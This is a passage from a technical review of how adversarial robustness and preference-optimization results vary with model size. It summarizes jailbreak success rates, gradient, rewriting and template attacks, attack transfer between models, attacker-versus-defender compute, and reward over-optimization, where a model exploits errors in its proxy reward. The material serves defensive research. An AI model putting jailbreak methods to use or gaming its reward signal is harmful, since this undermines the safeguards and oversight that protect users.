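Howe and colleagues studied the same question in language models. They turned Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion into classifiers by replacing the last layer and training each on 20,000 examples. They used both families for four tasks: recognizing spam, telling positive film reviews from negative ones, picking the more helpful of two conversations, and picking the more harmless of two. They used only Pythia for two more tasks, checking whether two passwords match and deciding which of two words is longer.

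A seventh task required Qwen2.5 chat models to refuse harmful requests in free text. Only the models with 3 billion parameters or more scored over 90% before any attack, so the small models are hard to compare with the large ones. On most of the classification tasks, even the smallest model did well before the attack, so differences afterwards reflect robustness more than ability.

Without adversarial training, the effect of size depended on the task. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. On the word-length task, size made no difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam.

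Larger models were steadily more robust only on the free-text task. Howe and colleagues suspect this is because the chat models had already received safety training, which larger models learn from more efficiently.

Later measurements on released models fit this explanation. In *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026), attack success falls from 70.8% on the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) to 51.2% at 7 billion and 12.6% at 72 billion. The Llama family shows a similar decline, from 65.6% at 1 billion to 17.4% at 70 billion. But models in the same family may differ in safety training as well as size, so these curves can't separate the two effects.

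The same study shows how much the choice between percentage points and odds can matter. Wrapping harmful requests in a jailbreak raised the success rate from 11.8% to 70.8% (59 points) on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and from 1.8% to 12.6% (10.8 points) on the largest. The effect differed less in odds, which the jailbreak multiplied by 18 on the smallest model and by 8 on the largest. Across all twelve models in the study, this factor ranged from 5.7 to 18.1.

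Reward models, which score answers during training, don't reliably become more robust with size either. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares three reward models from one family, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and no known adversarial training. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust, and one type of attack succeeded more often as the models grew.

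### What adversarial training adds

Adversarial training made models of every size more robust. On several tasks, five rounds cut attack success from over 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it under 5% for all sizes. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness but more compute overall, because each round takes more compute on a larger model. Howe and colleagues therefore call larger models more sample-efficient but less compute-efficient. A large model that started out more robust kept its advantage through training but didn't extend it.

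In a preregistered reanalysis of the same experiments, Canale calculated how much compute adversarial training needs to bring attack success on the spam task down to 10%. For Pythia models of up to 2.6 billion parameters, this compute grows with model size N as N^0.60, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. Doubling the model's size thus raises the compute needed to defend it by about 50%, while pretraining compute doubles. The defence takes about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model and 0.03% for the largest. Defending a larger model takes fewer training examples and a smaller share of pretraining compute, but more compute in absolute terms.

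The exponent may be too low. Howe and colleagues gave the smallest models 60 rounds and the largest 5 to spend similar amounts of compute at every size, so the attack strengthened much more slowly on the small models. Canale points out that this plausibly inflates the compute needed to defend them and makes the curve look flatter than it is. On the four smallest sizes, which all had the same number of rounds, he estimates an exponent of 0.25, but the interval of −0.37 to 0.87 is too wide to show whether the original exponent is too low.

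Besides training against an attack that uses the model's gradients to choose tokens, Howe and colleagues trained some Pythia models against a much weaker attack that tries tokens at random, then tested those models with the stronger attack. The weaker training lowered the attack's success rate on small models from above 95% to below 75%, but helped large models less. They suspect that a small model can learn a crude rule for spotting odd endings, which is enough to lower the rate from nearly 100%, whereas a large model starts with a lower rate and needs to learn subtler lessons.

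In Canale's reanalysis, every spam run with the strong training reached the 10% target, while no run with the weak training reached it on any of four tasks. The ranking of the two defences was the same at every model size he examined, but a test on small models alone would have made the weak training, which takes less compute, look more useful than it is.

### When the attack changes

A developer rarely knows in advance which attack a model will face. Training against the gradient-based attack also protected models from a weaker attack that builds up its text token by token, and model size did not affect this protection. Size did help when Howe and colleagues trained models on attacks at the end of the prompt and tested them on attacks placed 90% of the way through. Large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved more slowly with training or stopped improving.

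The model size needed for this depends on the task. Half a billion parameters were enough for detecting spam but not for the harder task of judging harmlessness.

The training didn't reliably protect models of any size when the attack came at the beginning of the prompt, though Howe and colleagues ran this test with only one random seed because it took a lot of compute. Larger size therefore appears to help only when the attack is similar enough to the one used in training. An experimenter who tested only the training attack would see little difference between large and small models in how well the defence transfers, and one who tested only the least similar attack would see none.

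### The race between attack and defence

Howe and colleagues combined their measurements in a plot that shows who gains when both sides spend more. The horizontal axis shows the compute D that the developer spends on adversarial training. The vertical axis shows the compute A that an attacker must spend on one input to reach a success rate of 2%. Both axes are logarithmic, and each model size has its own curve. If a curve is roughly straight with slope s, then

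A ∝ D^s.

With a slope of 1, a developer who doubles the compute used for defence forces the attacker to double the compute used for the attack. With a slope of 0.5, using 100 times more compute for defence forces the attacker to use only 10 times more. All the slopes on the spam task are below 1, so attack success rises if both sides double their compute. In this sense, the attacker has the advantage at every model size tested.

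The curves for larger models lie further up and to the left, so attackers need more compute to overcome a given amount of defence. Howe and colleagues conclude that if this shift continues, attacking a sufficiently large model will eventually take more compute than defending it. The case for the defender depends entirely on this shift. A comparison at one model size would miss it and show only the slope, which suggests that defenders are bound to fall behind.

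Part of that movement requires no gain in robustness. Suppose that after r rounds of training an attacker needs k·r^s iterations to succeed, and that this holds for small and large models alike. Each round of training and each iteration of the attack costs compute in proportion to the number of parameters N. In suitable units D = N·r and A = N·k·r^s, and therefore

A = k·N^(1−s)·D^s.

At a fixed defence budget, the compute an attacker needs now rises with N, even though a larger model is no more robust per round. With a slope of 0.5, a model 100 times larger would raise the curve tenfold. The attacker needs more compute only because a larger model takes more compute to run, as it does for all users.

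Dividing the compute used for adversarial training and for attacks by pretraining compute removes this effect for Pythia, because models of every size were trained on the same amount of text. When Howe and colleagues did this, larger models were still harder to attack than small ones after adversarial training that used 0.001% of pretraining compute. So the shift is partly real, though smaller than it looks in the plot of raw compute.

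The point at which attack takes more compute than defence is also less meaningful than it sounds, because the plot compares the total compute used to defend a model with the compute used to attack a single input. A developer builds the defence once, and the model may then face millions of attacks. At a success rate of 2%, an attacker who needs only one success on any input must try about 50 inputs, which takes 50 times as much compute. Whether a defence is worthwhile depends on these numbers and on the value of a successful attack. It could be worthwhile long before attack and defence take equal compute, or still inadequate after that point.

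The extrapolation also calls for caution because the training schedule varied with model size, with the number of rounds falling from 60 to 5 as the models grew. Adversarial training covered Qwen2.5 only up to 7 billion parameters, and all the models in the plot are classifiers rather than assistants. Most seriously, the slopes get worse for the defender when the attack differs from the one used in training. The extrapolation is therefore reasonable if the defender knows the attack in advance, but these experiments give much less reason to expect that larger models will shift the advantage to the defender when the attacker can choose another method.

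### Measuring risk against the attacker's compute

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) plotted the share of harmful requests that had succeeded as a function of the compute used so far. This compute included the operations in every attempt, including those of any helper model and of the model that judges the answers. Benchmarks usually report how often an attack succeeds within a fixed number of attempts, as if every attempt used the same amount of compute.

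The comparison covers three attacks on 200 harmful requests. One uses the target model's gradients, another has a second language model rewrite the request after each refusal, and a third inserts the request into ready-made templates. For Qwen2.5 chat models, the table gives the average compute, in trillions of operations, at which half the requests succeed, followed by the success rate after ten attempts.

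| Model size | Gradient attack | Rewriting attack | Template attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 20.0; 99% | 15.5; 99% | 8.2; 99% |
| 3B | 173.7; 81% | 33.9; 97% | 13.4; 98% |
| 7B | 399.7; 73% | 38.9; 97% | 22.8; 94% |

From the smallest model to the largest, the compute needed rises 20-fold for the gradient attack and only 2.8-fold for the templates. Much of this difference again comes from the compute used to run the models. The largest target is about 15 times the size of the smallest, and the gradient attack runs it more than a hundred times per attempt, while the template attack runs it once. Both totals also include a judge of constant size, which dampens the growth of both, but more so for the template attack because the judge makes up a larger share of its total. The success rates after ten attempts are easier to interpret and support the same conclusion, since greater size lowers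 the success of the gradient attack by 26 points and that of the templates by 5.

An attacker can also avoid the compute needed to optimize against a large model. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimized the gradient attack on the 0.5-billion-parameter model and then used the resulting text against Qwen3-8B, a newer model with 8 billion parameters. The attack succeeded on 15% of requests, and more compute on the small model hardly raised this figure. Transfer is therefore only a partial solution for the attacker, but it weakens any forecast in which defenders win because attacking large models takes a lot of compute.

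The most direct comparison of methods in the study involves Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, and a version of it that had gone through additional reinforcement learning for safety. These are the success rates after ten attempts:

| Attack | Qwen3-4B | With additional safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 36% | 67% |
| Rewriting | 98% | 75% |
| Template | 86% | 83% |

Under the rewriting attack, the two curves cross because the original model is more robust when the attacker uses little compute, but the safety-trained version is more robust when the attacker uses more. Under the gradient attack, the safety-trained version is less robust at every budget. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which contained natural-language attacks but nothing like the strings a gradient search produces.

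A developer who tested only one attack at one budget could therefore reach either conclusion about the same safety training. However, the attacks in this study were short. Ten steps is very few for a gradient attack. Howe and colleagues used up to 128, and the ranking might change again with a longer search.

Rankings sometimes hold across budgets and attacks. The same study tested four versions of Tulu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model, released at successive stages of training. They ranked consistently across the three attacks. Of the versions with any safety training, the one trained only to imitate good answers was the most robust, and later stages made the model easier to attack. A conventional test with ten attempts would have been enough to rank them.

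### Newer defences

Howe and colleagues named several newer defences that researchers should measure in the same way. One is latent adversarial training, which alters the numbers inside the model instead of the text. Effective alterations are easier to find this way because these numbers, unlike tokens, can change gradually. A search that takes less compute could change the slopes in the defender's favour. Another defence is circuit breaking, which trains a model to disrupt its own internal processing when it begins to produce harmful content.

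He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, estimate that even in latent adversarial training, an eight-step inner attack takes about two thirds of the compute. They searched for adversarial perturbations on a pruned copy of the model and trained only 0.0118% of the parameters, which reduced the compute per training step by an average of 29.6% but made the model moderately less robust.

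A developer with a fixed budget could use that saving to run about 1.4 times as many steps. A curve over training compute would show whether the additional steps recover the lost robustness, which a per-step comparison cannot show.

*MixAT* (2025) combines changes to the text with changes inside the model and covers a wider range of sizes. It makes most of its design choices on a model with 7 billion parameters, then applies the method to models with 8, 14 and 32 billion. On the largest, attack success ranged from 0 to 7.5% with MixAT, compared with 17.5 to 100% for a competing form of adversarial training. This counts against the strong claim that small-scale rankings are untrustworthy, because a method tuned at 7 billion parameters still did much better than its competitor on a model more than four times as large. However, the four models come from three families, so their results don't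 form a scaling curve and can't show whether the margin grows or shrinks with size.

The benefit of adversarial training can also depend on how much compute a model uses while answering. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) compares models that process images and text and that had received little or no, moderate, or extensive adversarial training. Extra compute while answering improved the robustness of the already robust models more than that of the others. The measured benefit of adversarial training would therefore be larger in a test that lets models reason at length than in one that requires an immediate answer.

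## Preference optimization: rankings that change between small and large models

SimPO, a preference optimization method that learns from the same pairs of answers as DPO, reportedly ranks last on small models and first on a larger one, which is the kind of reversal the strong claim requires. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, found that SimPO did worse than simply imitating good answers at 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and much better at 7 billion. Li measured accuracy on school mathematics, not safety, and a good part of the reversal depends on how the answers were scored.

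### The DPO and SimPO losses

Let x be a request, y_w the preferred ("winning") answer and y_l the losing one. The model in training gives answer y the probability π_θ(y|x), and a frozen copy from before the training gives it π_ref(y|x). DPO minimizes

L_DPO = −log σ( β log[π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] ).

Each logarithm in the brackets measures how much more likely an answer has become since training began. Their difference is positive if the winning answer has gained more than the losing one. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns this difference into a number between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability that the winning answer is better. Before the first update, both logarithms are zero, so the probability is σ(0) = 0.5 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If the constant β is small, the probabilities must change a lot before the loss becomes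 small, so the model ends up further from the frozen copy.

Because DPO compares only changes, the loss can be small while the losing answer is still the more probable one. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, found that this happens often. In almost half of the training pairs that DPO had learned to rank correctly by its own measure, the model still gave the losing answer the higher average log probability per token. They proposed the loss

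L_SimPO = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π_θ(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π_θ(y_l|x) − γ ),

where |y| is the number of tokens in an answer. Dividing by length gives an average per token, so a long answer doesn't score badly merely because it multiplies many probabilities together. The term γ is a target margin, and σ exceeds 0.5 only if the winning answer leads by more than γ. The frozen copy is gone, which cut the running time by about 20% compared with an ordinary implementation of DPO.

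The coefficient β multiplies a sum over all the tokens of an answer in the DPO loss, but an average over them in the SimPO loss. For an answer of a few hundred tokens, the average is a few hundred times smaller than the sum, so SimPO needs a much larger β. Meng and colleagues recommend 2.0 to 2.5 for SimPO, whereas they searched between 0.01 and 0.1 for DPO.

With both methods tuned, SimPO beat DPO in all four of the SimPO paper's main set-ups, which used models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, SimPO led by 3.8 to 6.4 percentage points after a correction for answer length. But when the same models were tested on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, SimPO trailed DPO by 7 points in one set-up and 5 in another, and the two were within a point of each other in the rest. So the ranking of SimPO and DPO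 depends on the outcome measured, even among models of similar size.

### SimPO's move from last to first

Li wrote software in which every method shares the same data loading, optimizer and evaluation, and made about 240 training runs with it, in some 235 GPU-hours. The main comparison covers eight methods on Qwen2.5 chat models of four sizes. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) imitates worked solutions. DPO, SimPO and two relatives of DPO called IPO and KTO learn from collected preferences. SGRPO, GSPO and CISPO are forms of reinforcement learning. All the training used GSM8K's practice problems, and these are the percentages of its 1,319 test problems that each model solved:

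| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – |
| GSPO | 19.9 | 39.6 | – | – |
| CISPO | 0.2 | 5.2 | – | – |

Among the methods that learn from fixed data, SimPO is last at the three smaller sizes and first at 7 billion parameters. It trails SFT by 15.7 points at 1.5 billion and leads it by 9.4 at 7 billion. The whole ranking reverses at 7 billion, where SFT falls from first to last and barely improves on the untrained model. Li concludes that results at 3 billion parameters or fewer don't predict the ranking at 7 billion, and advises developers to use SFT on small models and SimPO on large ones.

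The ranking also depends on the task. At 1.5 billion parameters, SFT, DPO, KTO, SimPO and SGRPO differ by up to 19.3 points on GSM8K but by only 0.54 on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. SimPO comes second on MATH, but with 5,000 problems each score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the order can't be distinguished from chance. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO has the lowest average of the five on three general reasoning tests, though by less than a point.

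### What else changed between 3 and 7 billion parameters

Even before training, the models' accuracy falls from 31.2% at 1.5 billion parameters to 10.7% at 3 billion, then rises to 75.8% at 7 billion. Mathematical ability is unlikely to vary with size in this way. Li used strict matching, which accepts an answer only if it appears in the required format. Under flexible matching, which also accepts numbers in other formats, the 3-billion-parameter model solves 62.9% of the problems, so most of its failures under strict matching were due to format.

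Li reports both scores for some of the runs:

| Size | SFT, strict | SimPO, strict | SFT, flexible | SimPO, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 54.7 | 43.4 | 55.6 | 43.1 |
| 3B | 18.0 | 6.9 | 44.3 | 40.6 |
| 7B | 76.4 | 85.8 | 80.3 | 81.0 |

Under strict matching, SimPO trails SFT by 11 points at the two smaller sizes and leads it by 9.4 at 7 billion parameters. Under flexible matching, it trails by 12.5 and 3.7 points at the smaller sizes and leads by 0.7 at 7 billion. With 1,319 problems, the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the 0.7-point lead is indistinguishable from zero. Switching from strict to flexible matching also moves SimPO from first to fourth of the five methods at 7 billion parameters. Under flexible matching, then, SimPO's large deficit closes as the models grow, but SimPO does not clearly overtake SFT.

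Flexible matching can also mark correct answers wrong. It usually takes the last number in the text, so a model that gives the right answer in the right format and then keeps writing can pass the strict test and fail the flexible one. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO scores 4.9 points lower under flexible matching, even though that rule is supposed to be more lenient. Li interprets the difference as a sign of excellent formatting, but it may equally mean that SimPO's model doesn't stop when it should. Either way, the strict score counts problems the model solved, so a fair measure of mathematical ability would probably put SimPO somewhat more than 0.7 points ahead of SFT.

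Whether training appears to improve accuracy can depend on the matching rule. At 3 billion parameters, SFT raises accuracy by 7 points under strict matching but lowers it by 19 under flexible matching. DPO and SimPO lower accuracy under flexible matching by 20 and 22 points, respectively.

The reversal between DPO and SFT is better supported than the one between SimPO and SFT. Under flexible matching, DPO trails SFT by 5.8 points at 1.5 billion parameters and by 1.4 at 3 billion, but leads by 4.7 at 7 billion. Format can't explain this reversal, but other differences between the runs might.

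The 7-billion-parameter runs all used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains small matrices added to them, while the main runs at smaller sizes trained every parameter. To test whether this difference caused the reversal, Li repeated SFT, DPO and SimPO with LoRA at 3 billion parameters. SFT scored 18.0% with LoRA and 18.4% with full training, DPO scored 16.0% and 14.4%, and SimPO scored 6.9% with both. This is only weak evidence that LoRA didn't cause the reversal, because formatting dominates the scores at that size. Nobody ran the decisive experiment, which is full training at 7 billion parameters.

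SFT also used different data: it trained on the reference solutions that come with GSM8K, whereas the preference pairs came from models' own attempts at the problems. A small model may learn a lot from the reference solutions, while a model that already solves three quarters of the problems may gain more from training on pairs of its own good and bad attempts. If so, the turning point depends on the data as much as on the loss.

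Many of the repeated runs produced identical models because the software never passed the random seed to the component that orders the training data. DPO at 1.5 billion parameters, for example, scored exactly 51.18% three times. When Li fixed the error and retrained at that size, DPO averaged 49.1%, and SimPO fell from 43.4% to 38.7%, with individual runs ranging from 36.9% to 41.1%. Two corrected DPO runs at 3 billion parameters differed by 4 points. The 7-billion-parameter results predate the fix, so each is effectively based on a single run. SimPO's 2-point lead over DPO at that size is well within the variation between seeds at the smaller sizes.

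The settings probably matter most. Every method at every size used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, and SimPO ran with β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5. Meng and colleagues, who introduced SimPO, recommend a β at least 20 times larger. To reach the target margin, the winning answer's average log probability per token must exceed the losing answer's by γ/β. Here γ/β is 5, so the winning answer's tokens must be about 150 times more probable on average. At the settings Meng and colleagues used, γ/β is between 0.12 and 0.8, so a factor of 1.1 to 2.2 is enough.

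Under SimPO's loss, a pair's influence on the training update is proportional to σ(γ − β·lead), where the lead is the preferred answer's average log probability minus the rejected answer's. With β = 2 and γ = 1, this factor falls from 0.73 to 0.27 as the lead grows from 0 to 1, so training soon concentrates on the pairs the model still ranks incorrectly. With β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, it falls only from 0.62 to 0.60, so training keeps widening the gap between answers the model already ranks correctly. This plausibly explains why SimPO did poorly on small models and even made the 3-billion-parameter model worse than no training. It doesn't explain why the same settings did well at 7 billion parameters, so size may still play a part. These runs don't show how a properly tuned SimPO would rank at any of the four sizes.

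### Twenty variants at one size

In a separate experiment, Li trained plain DPO and 19 modifications of it at 1.5 billion parameters, five times each. With 19 comparisons, chance would make about one look significant at the usual 5% level, so Li divided that level by 19 and required p < 0.0026. No modification beat plain DPO by this standard. The best, ORPO, scored 53.9% against plain DPO's 49.8% (p = 0.013). Only SimPO, again at its unusual settings, differed significantly from plain DPO, scoring 11.5 points lower.

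This is weaker evidence of equality than it seems. With five runs per method and a standard deviation of about 2 points, a modification needed a lead of roughly 5 or 6 points to pass the test. Li states that the design could detect effects of 1 point, but ORPO's 4-point lead did not pass. Twelve of the twenty methods also had identical final training losses for all five seeds, which suggests that the seed error affected this experiment too. Those identical losses are hard to reconcile with the accuracies, which vary across seeds for every method.

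The experiment is also a single-point comparison. If rankings at 1.5 billion parameters don't carry over to 7 billion, the finding that these modifications make no difference doesn't carry over either. In the main comparison, DPO, IPO and KTO were within about 3 points of each other at 1.5 billion parameters and within 4 at 7 billion, so there is little sign that the gap grows. But most of the other modifications have no result at a second size.

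### Comparisons with tuned settings

In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) compared eight direct alignment algorithms, methods such as DPO that train on preferences without a separate reward model. They tuned each method separately at each model size, trying at least six values of β with up to four learning rates for most methods. Every method started from the same SFT model.

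The tuning mattered more than most of the choices between methods. In a summarization task at 3 billion parameters, tuning β raised the win rates of two methods, ASFT and ORPO, by 43.4 and 7.0 points. With 8-billion-parameter models and general chat data, the gains were 8.3 and 3.5 points. The best β also changed with model size. For DPO on the chat data, it was 0.01 at 3 billion parameters and 0.003 at 8 billion, so fixing it at either value would have handicapped DPO at the other size.

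After tuning, the eight methods were hard to tell apart at 3 billion parameters. On summarization, seven of them had win rates between 90.2 and 92.6%, and on the chat data their confidence intervals overlapped. At 8 billion parameters, they separated into two groups. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO won 19.0 to 21.5% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult technical requests, and the other four won 13.5 to 17.3%.

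Pairwise methods such as DPO and SimPO depend only on the difference between the two answers' scores, while pointwise methods push the winning answer's score up and the losing answer's score down separately. At 8 billion parameters, the pairwise–pointwise split gave the largest difference on every measure among the 70 ways of dividing the eight methods into two groups of four (p = 1/70, or 0.014). The results at 3 billion were mixed. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model showed the same split as the 8-billion-parameter Llama. In mathematics, where the experiments used Qwen2.5 and needed no judge, the two groups performed equally at 7 billion parameters but differed at 14 billion.

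This supports the weak form of the claim, with better controls than Li's study, because a test at 3 billion parameters would have missed a difference of several points that appears at 8 billion. It doesn't support the strong form, since no group that clearly led at the small size fell behind at the larger one. Within the pairwise group, SimPO's 21.5% and DPO's 19.0% have intervals of about ±2 points, so their order is uncertain even at 8 billion parameters. SimPO at its tuned settings showed no collapse on small models comparable to the one Li found, although the tasks and model families differ.

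Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that this pattern arises because pointwise methods use capacity to keep adjusting the scores of pairs that the model already ranks correctly. On a task that is very hard for the model, neither kind of method has capacity to spare and both do equally badly, while on an easy task there is enough capacity for both. The gap between them should therefore be widest at intermediate difficulty, and on a fixed task it should first grow with model size and then shrink. Their data fit the predicted growth. The evidence for the shrinkage comes from the summarization task, which was easy for a small model, and nobody has yet followed one task through both phases.

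### A safety outcome

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, whose widening lead over DPO the first section mentioned, measures what safety researchers care about more directly. The proposed method, Staged-Competence, keeps the DPO loss and changes the order of the examples:

1. The untrained model answers every request. A pair counts as easy if this answer resembles the safe response more than the unsafe one.
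2. The developer sorts the pairs from easy to hard and divides them into three equal stages.
3. Within a stage, training starts with the easiest pairs and admits harder ones at a decreasing rate.
4. After each stage, the current model replaces the frozen copy in the DPO loss.

The experiment used Qwen3 models from which other people had removed the safety training. The models were trained on about 8,700 preference pairs, then tested with harmful requests from three benchmarks that differ from the training data. Staged-Competence lowered the harmful response rate more than standard DPO did, by 1.6 points at 1.7 billion parameters, 13 points at 4 billion and 29 points at 8 billion. Under jailbreak attacks, its advantage was 5 points at the smallest size and about 26 points at the two larger sizes.

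The gap widened because standard DPO got worse, while Staged-Competence hardly changed, with a harmful response rate of 2 to 8% at every size. Standard DPO's rate must therefore have been below 10% at 1.7 billion parameters, and it averaged 33% at 8 billion. A developer who tested only the smallest model would have seen almost no reason to prefer Staged-Competence.

It is uncertain how much of this trend comes from size. Each point is a single run, and in the main experiments of *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, standard DPO's rate on one benchmark had a standard deviation of 10 points across three seeds. Those experiments used slightly less training data and found a reduction of 24.8 points for Qwen3-8B. With Llama and Yi models of 8 and 9 billion parameters, the reductions were 8.2 and 7.7 points. Changing the model family at nearly constant size therefore changed the reduction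 by about 17 points, more than going from 4 to 8 billion parameters did within Qwen3.

The starting models differed too. One person had removed the safety training from the two smaller Qwen3 models and another from the largest, and the different procedures may have made the largest model easier or harder to retrain than the others. This could explain part of the last step in the trend but not the rise from 1.6 to 13 points. Finally, all sizes used the same β and learning rate. The experimenters held these fixed so that any difference would reflect the curriculum, but the same settings may not suit DPO equally well at 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. Settings that suit only small models would produce the same decline with size that DPO showed.

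### The training budget as a second axis

All these comparisons vary model size and mostly keep the amount of training fixed. Li gave every method three passes through the same small amount of data, or about 150 parameter updates. At 1.5 billion parameters, SGRPO led SFT by 3.6 points but took 12 times as much GPU time because it also had to generate solutions. It is unknown whether SFT would catch up if given 12 times the compute. If SimPO takes 20% less time per run than DPO, a developer can make 25% more updates with it in the same GPU time.

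Rankings can change with the amount of training data even when model size is fixed. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on different amounts of SFT data before preference optimization, from about 2,000 to 208,000 conversations. With 3% of the data, the pointwise method ASFT beat SimPO and ORPO. Above 5%, the pairwise methods generally led. However, they had tuned the settings for the full dataset, so the methods that lost at 3% may have lost only because their settings were wrong for that amount of data.

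The curriculum method's results also depend on the amount of data, and the effect differs by model. With half of the preference pairs, Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers to 46% of the requests on average. This rate fell to 16% with three quarters of the pairs and 4% with all of them. With standard DPO on all the pairs, it was 33%. The Llama model's rate under the curriculum method stayed between 10 and 12% throughout. Comparing the curriculum method on half the data with full-data DPO would therefore have made it look worse on Qwen3 but clearly better on Llama. With a different dataset four times as large, the method's advantage over DPO rose to 35.3 points on Qwen3-8B and fell slightly, to 6.6 points, on Llama.

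### When more training makes the model worse

Preference training optimizes a proxy for what people want, such as the score from a reward model trained on a limited number of comparisons. At first, the proxy score and true quality rise together. Further optimization can teach the model to exploit the proxy's errors, so that true quality falls while the proxy score keeps rising, a problem called reward over-optimization.

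Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured reward model overoptimization by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for pairs of answers, then optimized against the smaller models while tracking the gold score. The gold score rose roughly as √K and then declined, where K is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimized model's distribution of answers has moved from the original one. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found a similar rise and fall with direct methods such as DPO, so leaving out the separate reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization.

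Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the gold score when the model writes N answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gain over the original model is αd − βd², where d = √K and β is a fitted constant unrelated to the β in DPO. The first term is the benefit of optimization, and the second is the damage from exploiting the proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β).

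Two methods with curves of this shape can easily change places. Suppose that method A gains d − 0.25d² and method B gains 0.7d − 0.1d²:

| Divergence K | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 1.20 |
| 16 | 0.00 | 1.20 |

An experimenter will prefer A if both methods stop at K = 1 and B if both stop at K = 9. Comparing them at K = 9 identifies the better method here, because B's peak of 1.23 is higher than A's peak of 1.00, but a longer budget doesn't always do so. A third method that gains 1.6d − 0.5d² reaches 1.28 at K = 2.6, higher than B ever gets, but falls to 0.30 by K = 9 and looks far worse there. The reinforcement-learning curves that Khatri and colleagues fitted level off, so a longer run brings each method closer to its best. With over-optimization, each method needs its own stopping point, which the experimenter has to choose using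 a measure of quality other than the proxy.

The best stopping point also moves with the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, added this quantity to the older laws. If M is the number of comparisons, they proved for an idealized model that the gain in true reward is at most

σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

In this formula, σ is the standard deviation of true reward among answers, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given request. The bound has two parts because the gain is limited by both how far the model moves and how much data it has. A model that has moved only a distance K from its starting point can't pick out answers more than σ√(2K) better than average. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant. The best of n normally distributed values lies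 only about σ√(2 log n) above the mean, so the data can't identify anything better than that. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), moving further adds no benefit and gives the model more room to exploit the proxy's errors.

More data helps slowly because M, the number of comparisons, enters through √(log M), which grows by just 40% as M rises from 600 to 300,000. Aouad and colleagues tested this over that range with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. For each proxy, they found the N at which selecting the best of N answers gave the highest gold score. The peak gain closely followed a + b√(log M), with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy, compared with 0.80 for √M and 0.57 for M. A plain logarithm fitted that proxy almost as well (0.990), and √(log M) was clearly the better fit only for the larger proxies.

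The useful range of K also grows with the amount of data. If every answer were relevant (p = 1), the range would end near K = 7 for 600 comparisons and near K = 13 for 300,000. A stopping point chosen for a small preference dataset would then end training too early on a large one, while one chosen for the large dataset would risk over-optimization on the small one. These numbers come from selecting or reweighting answers that a fixed model had already written, so they may not apply exactly to methods that change the model's parameters.

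Experiments on preference methods show signs of the same effect. Meng and colleagues found that raising SimPO's target margin γ kept improving how accurately the model ranked new pairs, while its win rate rose and then fell. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* found that five passes per stage slightly degraded the Yi model through over-optimization, so it used four passes for the new method on that model but kept five for standard DPO. That is reasonable when training a model for use, but it means the comparison adjusted the stopping point for only one of the two methods.

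Gorbatovski and colleagues avoided this by varying β for every method, keeping the best learning rate for each β, and plotting quality against divergence. Each method then has a curve with its own best point. At 8 billion parameters, the pairwise methods reached higher win rates than the pointwise ones, but the confidence intervals overlapped.

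## Refusal, prompting and human-feedback training across model sizes

Researchers at Anthropic tested prompts, imitation and human feedback on models of several sizes before DPO existed. Some of these methods made small models less capable but did not harm large ones, so testing only small models would have made those methods look worse than they are.

### Costs that only small models pay

Askell and colleagues started with the simplest method, a prompt. They placed 14 invented conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, about 4,600 words in all, before each request. With the prompt, models more often picked the better of two answers on a test of these three qualities, and larger models improved more. The prompt made small models do worse on language and programming tests, presumably by confusing them, while large models did about equally well with and without it.

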